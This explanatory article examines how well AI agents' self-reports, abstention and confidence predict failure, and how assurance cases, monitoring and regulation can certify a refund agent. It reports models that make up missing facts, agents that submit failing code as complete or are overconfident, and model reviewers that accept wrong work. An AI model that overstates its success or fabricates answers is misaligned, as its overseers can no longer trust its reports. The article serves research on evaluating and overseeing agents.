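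Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine was SWE-bench, in which agents repair software. An agent that reports it can't solve a SWE-bench task scores the same as one that submits a faulty repair.

The calculation proves that accuracy scoring rewards guessing, but not that this is why current models guess. Kalai and colleagues also describe a cause that arises earlier in training. Language models first learn to predict text, and some facts appear in that text only once. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should state a false birthday at least 20% of the time. Later training can reduce such errors. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* stresses that they aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain, though later training may not teach it to.

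### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models abstain when they should, using 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, concern recent events, or have no known answer. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, for instance by pointing out the missing weight. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments matched human labels in 88% of a sample.

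Results ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on another, a set of medical questions. Larger models did little better than small ones. On average, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the 8-billion version.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that training to reason at length reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on maths and science questions, where this training is meant to improve performance. The models' reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but their final answers were definite. Sometimes a model made up information that was missing from the question and used it to calculate an answer.

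The Tülu 3 models are available from each stage of their training, so their abstention can be compared across stages. It mostly improved while the model learned from examples and human preferences, but got worse in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this reward caused the decline. Kalai and colleagues' calculation about incentives would predict such a decline, but results from one family of models aren't enough to confirm the explanation.

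These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, tested newer models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 4,326 factual questions. Each question came with a scoring rule that stated the credit for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer.

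All four models abstained more when the penalty for a wrong answer was higher. But Kalai and colleagues report that at penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. At a penalty of 9, a negative score means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right, although the rule made answering worthwhile only when an answer was more than 90% likely to be right.

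In one simple check, the model answered each question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. With the scoring rule in the prompt, the check scored higher than the ordinary method for every model at every penalty. When there was no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the rule, the check reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who ranked models by accuracy would have rejected it.

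The refund agent could similarly decide each request twice before it pays. This would catch some unstable decisions, but not a gift-card request that the agent misjudges the same way both times.

### Agents that assess a whole task

A refund takes many steps, so the shop needs to know whether the whole task will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can predict this, using 100 difficult software repairs from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model wrote the repair. Another copy, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the probability of success before the work began, during the work, or after seeing the finished repair. In another version, it had instructions to look for bugs first.

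| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the work | Predicted after looking for bugs | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident. Their estimates were also close to chance at separating repairs that worked from repairs that failed, and seeing the finished repair didn't seem to help. The estimates made beforehand had a slightly higher AUROC for each model, though the differences were well within the margin of error. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC after the work runs from 0.46 to 0.70. In one case, the model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting.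 It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible repair, but the repair failed.

Estimates made during the work were no more useful for warning of failure. Confidence fell during the task in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's, but it fell by about the same amount whether the run succeeded or failed. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 17%, which was too low.

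Overconfidence alone is easy to correct. *Platt scaling* fits a curve that converts each stated probability into one that matches the observed success rate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this reduced the average gap between confidence and success on these tasks from 42 percentage points to 1. But the AUROC stayed at 0.58, because it depends only on the order of the probabilities, which the curve doesn't change. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a threshold that sends 10% of the good repairs to a reviewer would catch only about 16% of the bad ones.

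Asking several models doesn't solve this either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction about a task's success in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A vote among three agents could therefore falsely reassure the refund shop.

Kaddour and colleagues used only coding tasks and models from late 2025. Each model had between 22 and 35 successes, too few to rule out moderate discrimination. The study shows large overconfidence, and a test of newer models also suggests overconfidence.

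### Mistakes that later work builds on

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) evaluated ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 280 chains of 20 requests each, built from the histories of 140 open-source projects. An agent received one request at a time, each in a fresh conversation, and submitted its code when it considered the request complete. Hidden tests then checked the code, but the agent never learned the result. The next request started from the code the agent had left behind.

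Submitting work is a simple kind of self-report, and it looks reliable on single requests. Starting from correct code, the agents completed about 95% of requests. But over a whole chain of requests, they finished with a fully working program in only 51% of attempts, and did so without any mistakes along the way in only 39%. Much of this drop comes from small error rates adding up over the chain. If each request independently has a 4.5% chance of failing, the chance of 20 successes in a row is about 40%.

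The agents also seldom recovered from their mistakes. Results for four of the ten show the pattern:

| Agent | Chains completed | Next request succeeds, no earlier failures | Next request succeeds, three or more earlier failures | Failing tests repaired without a message | Failing tests repaired after a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 78.1% | 30.1% | 60.0% |
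| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 93.9% | 69.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 92.1% | 79.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 90.7% | 66.5% | 22.4% | 35.8% |

Some of the drop after earlier failures occurs because hard requests tend to follow one another. To separate this from the effect of the failures themselves, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests on the developers' own code, where the agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often. Who had written the earlier code made little difference as long as it was correct, and agents did only one point worse on average on their own verified code than on human code.

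Having the models review finished code was not a reliable safeguard. Each model judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. On average, the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

This test was hard by design. Agents had submitted all the wrong implementations as complete, so they had probably already fixed the obvious mistakes. The 53% therefore concerns the mistakes that matter most for a certificate, those the agent has failed to notice, and doesn't estimate how well models review code in general.

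An outside check recovered part of the loss. After each failed request, the agent was told that verification had failed, without any details, and had one chance to repair its work. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual agents. For three of the ten agents, the gain could have been due to chance. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which the agent broke something that had worked before, by 3 to 9 points.

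In this experiment, the outside check used the same hidden tests that defined success, so it never missed a mistake, whereas a real check would miss some. When Cuadron and Gupta wrongly rejected one in ten correct submissions, the share of completed projects fell by at most 2 percentage points. For two models, telling the agent once which test had failed worked about as well as three rounds of the bare message "verification failed".

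The study is a preprint and covers only Python projects, many of them small. Language models wrote and checked the specifications, and no person has reviewed them yet. The main results use a single *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools, but four models also ran under three other harnesses and completed no more chains there. Code can also pass the fixed tests without giving users what they wanted.

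The refund shop could run a similar check by comparing the bank's payment log with the order record after every refund. This would catch a double payment before the next agent relies on the record, but not a gift-card refund that was never due, because both records would show the same payment.

### Ways to make self-reports more informative

Asking a model to look for bugs improved calibration for all three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study. In one task, the proposed repair was a one-line addition that turned out to fail. A model that reviewed it in the ordinary way gave it an 85% chance of being correct. When asked to look for bugs, the model noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the repair a 25% chance.

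For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new instructions lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad repairs (11 and 12 points). Platt scaling achieves more than that without reviewing the code again. For the other two models, confidence fell further on bad repairs than on good ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. This would make confidence better at separating good repairs from bad ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. The review also cost about twice as much. Nobody in the study tried the instructions on another kind of task, so a refund shop would have to test them itself.

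Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a suitable instruction made models abstain more often on unanswerable questions, without many more unnecessary abstentions. They tested it on many kinds of question, but the instruction described the situations in which the model should abstain. The shop could write a similar instruction, but it would cover gift cards only if the writer had thought to include them.

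Training does more than prompting to help a model judge what it knows, and the clearest evidence here of how well that ability holds up under new conditions is still Kadavath and colleagues' tests on new tasks. Some of the ability carried over, but the calibration often didn't. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trains models so that their replies to "Do you know the answer?" match the answers they actually give. In one example, the original model correctly named a brown, fibrous coal as lignite, but claimed not to know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?". After training, it named lignite both times. In another, the original model said it didn't know when asked the question alone, but invented a detailed answer when the same opening was added. The trained model declined both times.

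Such consistency is useful because an operator can at least predict the agent's actions from its reply. But a model that is sure of a wrong answer can also be consistent. If the refund agent has wrongly learned that all purchases are refundable within 30 days, it will report that it knows what to do with a gift card and then apply that rule. Kaddour and colleagues used models with no special training in assessing their own tasks. They suggest such training as a next step and expect the main difficulty to be obtaining enough tasks with known outcomes.

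A model's internal states may contain information that its answers leave out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states indicate whether a problem is solvable, but that the models often fail to abstain when it isn't. This fits the doubts that Kirichenko and colleagues found in written reasoning, and it suggests that models sometimes fail to abstain despite having the relevant information, which a probe might recover. The probes of running agents described earlier had mixed results, although one measure of internal states still worked when a different language model played the customers, a modest change of conditions. An unsolvable maths problem is also easier to recognise than a refund request that only looks ordinary, because the contradiction or gap is in the problem itself.

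Anyone who uses an agent's confidence as a monitor must assume that it will separate right from wrong decisions as well next month as it did in testing. The shop can check this for ticket refunds while clerks still decide them, if the agent records its own decision and confidence for each request. The engineers can then use the clerks' answers to mark the agent's decisions right or wrong and compute the AUROC, but they need a reasonable number of errors. If the agent gets 100 of 2,000 requests wrong and the AUROC is 0.6, the 95% margin of error is about 0.06, which is small enough to tell a useless signal from a good one. With ten errors, the margin would be roughly 0.2.

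## Writing the certificate and keeping it valid

After this testing, the refund shop has code reviews, calibration records, and logs of forced timeouts and clerks' decisions. A bank or regulator that had no part in the work needs to see which claim each result supports. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. It is usually called a safety case when the claim is that the system is acceptably safe to use.

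### From a top claim to its evidence

The argument starts with one top claim and divides it until each part is narrow enough to check against evidence. Suppose the shop claims that wrong refund decisions will cost it at most €25,000 a month on average. For this to hold, the agent must rarely err on ordinary requests and must cope with timeouts, the monitor must detect outside requests, and the fallback must stop the payment after an alarm. The invented certificate below covers each part. All error rates are 95% upper bounds, and the engineers set the limits before testing.

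The certificate covers version 3 of the refund agent, with version 7 of the refund policy, a named model version and a fixed list of tools. It applies to refund requests in English or Chinese for goods the shop sold, as long as no more than 1 payment in 500 times out. It is valid from 1 November 2026 to 31 January 2027, unless a listed change occurs first.

| Claim | Evidence | Bridge assumption |
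|---|---|---|
| No refund above €200 without a clerk, and no second refund for an order | Proof from the payment code | Every payment passes through this code |
| At most 0.1% of ordinary requests decided wrongly | No errors in 3,000 randomly chosen requests | Coming requests resemble last month's |
| At most 1% decided wrongly after a timeout | No errors in 300 forced timeouts | Real timeouts resemble the forced ones |
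| At most 15% of outside requests missed | 20 of 200 missed, so at most 14.2% | Coming outside requests resemble the four kinds tested |
| At most 2% of ordinary requests flagged | Threshold set on 999 requests, so at most 1.6% | Coming ordinary requests resemble these |
| The fallback fails after at most 1% of alarms | No failures in 500 forced alarms, so at most 0.6% | Real alarms follow the same path |

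**Not claimed:**

- that the monitor detects kinds of request nobody has tested
- that the agent can judge concert tickets
- that clerks decide correctly
- that the error rates hold against fraudsters who adapt to the agent

A reader can now check whether the parts add up to the top claim. With 100,000 requests a month, of which 100 are outside requests, and a loss of €200 for every error, the limits are:

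| Source of loss | Cases a month | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests decided wrongly | 100 | €20,000 |
| Outside requests missed, or flagged without the fallback working | 15 | €3,000 |
| Wrong decisions after timeouts | 2 | €400 |
| Total | 117 | €23,400 |

The total is below €25,000, but four of the bounds used to calculate it each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the shop can be only 80% confident that all four hold. The most important assumption for detection is that the outside requests are of tested kinds. If all 100 are of an untested kind and the monitor misses every one, the loss rises to about €40,000.

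Failure rates can safely be added even if the failures are related, but multiplying them assumes that the failures are independent. Suppose the shop adds a second agent to review payments, and each of the two safeguards misses 14% of outside requests. Together they miss about 2% if their errors are independent, but 14% if they miss the same requests. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* measured this with two copies of one model, where the second continued the first one's work. When at least one copy failed, both failed 90% of the time. Given their individual failure rates of about 38% and 37%, that figure would be 23% if the failures were independent. Some of the excess may come from errors that the first copy passed on. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association, but choosing one from a different vendor did not weaken it further.

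### How an outsider judges the claims

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) works through a similar record for an invented refund agent. The record lists each claim as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. A claim about a rate counts as supported only if the rate's upper bound is within a limit set before the test.

In the example, testers force the agent to attempt 25 refunds above its limit, and none goes through. The upper bound on the rate at which such refunds go through is 13.7%, above the 10% allowed, so the claim remains unresolved. The developers then add a check outside the model, and a separate team makes 60 attempts. Again none goes through, which lowers the bound to 6.0% and supports the claim.

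Full deployment is still not allowed, because the record also contains the claim that no unauthorised refund is ever completed, and there is no evidence from real use. The outcome is a 30-day pilot on 5% of the tickets. Under Srivastava's rules, the 5% cap does not count as a safeguard by itself, because it limits only how many customers a failure can reach. The pilot also depends on checks outside the model that block the harmful actions.

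A pilot can't show that something never happens, so the refund shop's certificate supports its payment limits with a proof. Srivastava invented all the numbers in the example and says nobody has tested whether the framework improves decisions.

The reader also needs to know who produced the evidence. Hsu and colleagues propose three levels: the institution compiles its own documents and settings, the institution runs its own tests on the agent, or a qualified outsider runs the tests. If parts of a claim have different levels, the lowest becomes the headline level for the whole claim. An outside audit of the payment limits therefore couldn't make a self-tested monitor look independently verified.

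### Whether the evidence settles the decision

Even accurate evidence may not be enough to decide whether to deploy. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, propose a test that groups together all candidates with the same reported evidence. The evidence is complete for a decision if, within each group, the same decision is right for every candidate. If the right decision differs within a group, no score or confidence figure calculated from that evidence alone can distinguish its members.

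For example, a report that contains only accuracy can group the refund agent that pays twice after a timeout with the one that asks the bank. Adding the results of forced timeouts separates them.

Mansouri and Arai applied the idea to chemicals, materials and image classifiers, but not to agents. In Tox21, a public collection of laboratory tests on chemicals, they used seven test results as evidence and an eighth as the basis for the decision. The audit found 97.9% of the evidence groups mixed. A single exception makes a group mixed, however, and following the majority in each group gave the wrong decision for only 1.19% of chemicals.

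A more cautious rule decided immediately only if at least 50 known chemicals in the group all agreed, and otherwise ran the eighth test. The error rate fell to 0.027%, but more than 99% of the chemicals needed the extra test. The rule saved money only if a test cost less than 1.18% of the cost of a wrong decision. At the refund shop, a €3 review costs 1.5% of a €200 loss, so with the same error rates the rule wouldn't save money. On a collection of materials data, where the majority rule erred in 20.3% of cases, the break-even cost of a test was 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision.

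The shop can run this test on its past requests. Suppose 100 requests look identical in the fields the agent reads, but clerks approved 60 and refused 40. Any fixed rule based on those fields gets at least 40 wrong, so the agent needs more information, such as the photo. The test only works if the groups of identical requests are large enough, because with enough fields every request forms its own group, and a single request can't show both an approval and a refusal.

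### What regulators and standards ask for

**The EU's AI Act mainly requires documented tests.** Under Article 15, high-risk systems must be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this. It sets no error rates and doesn't explicitly require a system to detect unfamiliar inputs. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to bring it to a safe stop. Providers document their tests and, for many uses, assess compliance themselves. Hsu and colleagues object that this doesn't measure a deployed agent's reliability.

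The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to it.

**Aviation guidance comes closest to asking for a proof.** In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, asks applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate, monitor whether inputs stay within them, and tell the user when they don't. Applicants should also give a mathematical bound on how much worse the model may do on new data than on its training data, and check that bound on test data. If the remaining risk is too high, they should add another layer of protection.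 The bound holds only if the new data come from the same source as the training data. The paper is guidance, and EASA proposed more formal specifications in November 2025.

**The new UN rules for driverless vehicles require manufacturers to argue that their vehicles are safe and to support that argument with tests.** A UN forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal, manufacturers must submit this argument (a safety case), test vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor them after release. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that a vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. A report of the forum's March session, on GlobalAutoRegs, says the draft relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

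The older UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is more specific about fallback. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds and then begins a manoeuvre to stop, which an examiner can test directly. A broad safety case can cover situations for which nobody has written a test, but its value depends on the people who judge it. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the new UN rules a beginning and cautions against treating them as final proof that the technology works. A UN official told AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, while WAM reported a wait of about a month.

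### Changes that void the certificate

Under the scope rule in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, a model upgrade voids the whole certificate. This suits a single success rate for a complete system, because every part of the system affects that rate. The refund certificate contains separate claims, and some don't depend on the model:

| Change | Claims that need new evidence |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases a new model version | Ordinary decisions and timeouts, and both monitor claims if the monitor uses the model's outputs |
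| The agent gets a tool for issuing vouchers | Payment limits, until someone checks that vouchers pass through the same code, and decisions that involve the tool |
| The refund period falls from 60 days to 30 | Ordinary decisions and timeouts |
| The Chinese share of requests rises from 10% to 50% | Ordinary decisions and false alarms |

Srivastava proposes a general rule for deciding whether evidence still holds after a component changes. Engineers record which components each piece of evidence depends on and how strongly. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, a minor one requires a new test, and a small patch requires a person to confirm that the evidence still applies. The consequences are milder when the evidence depends less on the changed component. If nobody has recorded the dependencies, any change larger than a patch requires a new test.

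This avoids repeating every test after every update, but a missing entry in the record can leave outdated evidence in force. The proposal also doesn't model how many small patches can add up to a large change. Srivastava suggests a limit on accumulated changes. Hsu and colleagues mention the opposite default, in which a certificate lapses after a fixed number of days unless someone renews it with new evidence.

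An agent that keeps **learning during use** has no fixed version for a certificate to cover. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Users who object to a refusal often have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less. After six months, the original test of its refusals no longer describes the model in use. Continuous testing may not solve this, because the model could also learn from the tests.

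The post suggests several responses, including a limit on how far the model may drift before someone must reassess it, logs of what it learned, and a separation between parts that learn and parts that stay fixed, but it acknowledges that none is fully developed. EASA's concept paper avoids the problem by covering only models frozen at approval. The AI Act allows learning without a new assessment if the provider specified the changes in advance and documented them in the original assessment. That may be hard for open-ended learning from customers.

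The Oxford post distinguishes such learning from memory, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. But memory also matters for a certificate, because if the refund agent saves a note that a certain customer is always honest, its next decision may change as much as it would after retraining. Srivastava's record therefore lists memory among the components that can invalidate evidence when they change.

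### Monitoring that triggers a new assessment

Monitoring after release is useful for the certificate if each measurement can show that a particular claim or assumption has failed. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, calls such measurements safety performance indicators. The refund shop could use these:

- **A second refund for one order** disproves the claim about payment limits, so the agent stops at once.
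- **More than 1 payment in 500 timing out** means the agent has left its operating conditions.
- **200 outside requests a month instead of 100** raise the calculated loss from €23,400 to €26,400, above the limit in the top claim.
- **More than 2,000 false alarms in a month** indicate that ordinary requests have changed or the threshold is wrong.

Missed outside requests are harder to track. If the monitor misses ten among about 99,000 unflagged requests, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 10% chance of containing any of them. The shop can instead send known outside requests through the live system each month, with payment disabled, and count how many the monitor flags. This tests the monitor only on the kinds of outside request the shop already knows about.

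The clerks need monitoring as well. Hsu and colleagues argue that approval by a person counts as a safeguard only if the person examines the proposals. They suggest recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject something, and occasionally inserting a wrong proposal that the system will block even if a reviewer approves it. If clerks approve almost everything within seconds, the agent is in practice deciding alone, even if its settings require approval.

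People should decide in advance what happens when an alarm goes off. In Srivastava's illustrative defaults, serious harm stops the system until a review is complete. If a safeguard fails a new test, the decision goes to a higher authority, or the system stops if there is no other barrier. For the highest-priority risks, people review the signals weekly and retest safeguards monthly, and permission to operate expires after at most 90 days. The refund certificate's three months would slightly exceed that limit.

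### The danger of arguing for a conclusion

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that assurance cases invite confirmation bias. Someone whose task is to argue that a system is safe tends to look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. The usual example is Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for decades.

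The refund shop could make the same mistake. Its agent has handled hundreds of thousands of requests, and an engineer who expects the monitor to work might dismiss a gift card case that the monitor missed as an unrealistic test. Setting the limits and the rules for excluding trials before testing makes such a failure harder to dismiss. Having a separate team choose the outside requests also helps, especially if its task is to make the monitor fail.

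Leveson recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) builds this into the argument by recording *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim might be false. A defeater for the claim about payment limits might be "A clerk's tool can send money without passing through the counter." The engineers then have to rule it out with evidence, change the system or leave the doubt visible in the certificate. Drawing on Mansouri and Arai's test, a reviewer can also ask whether an agent with exactly this evidence could still be one that the shop shouldn't deploy.

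These practices can't expose a doubt that nobody thinks of. Srivastava warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for future study of the framework, including that independent testers find failures that a system's own developers miss.
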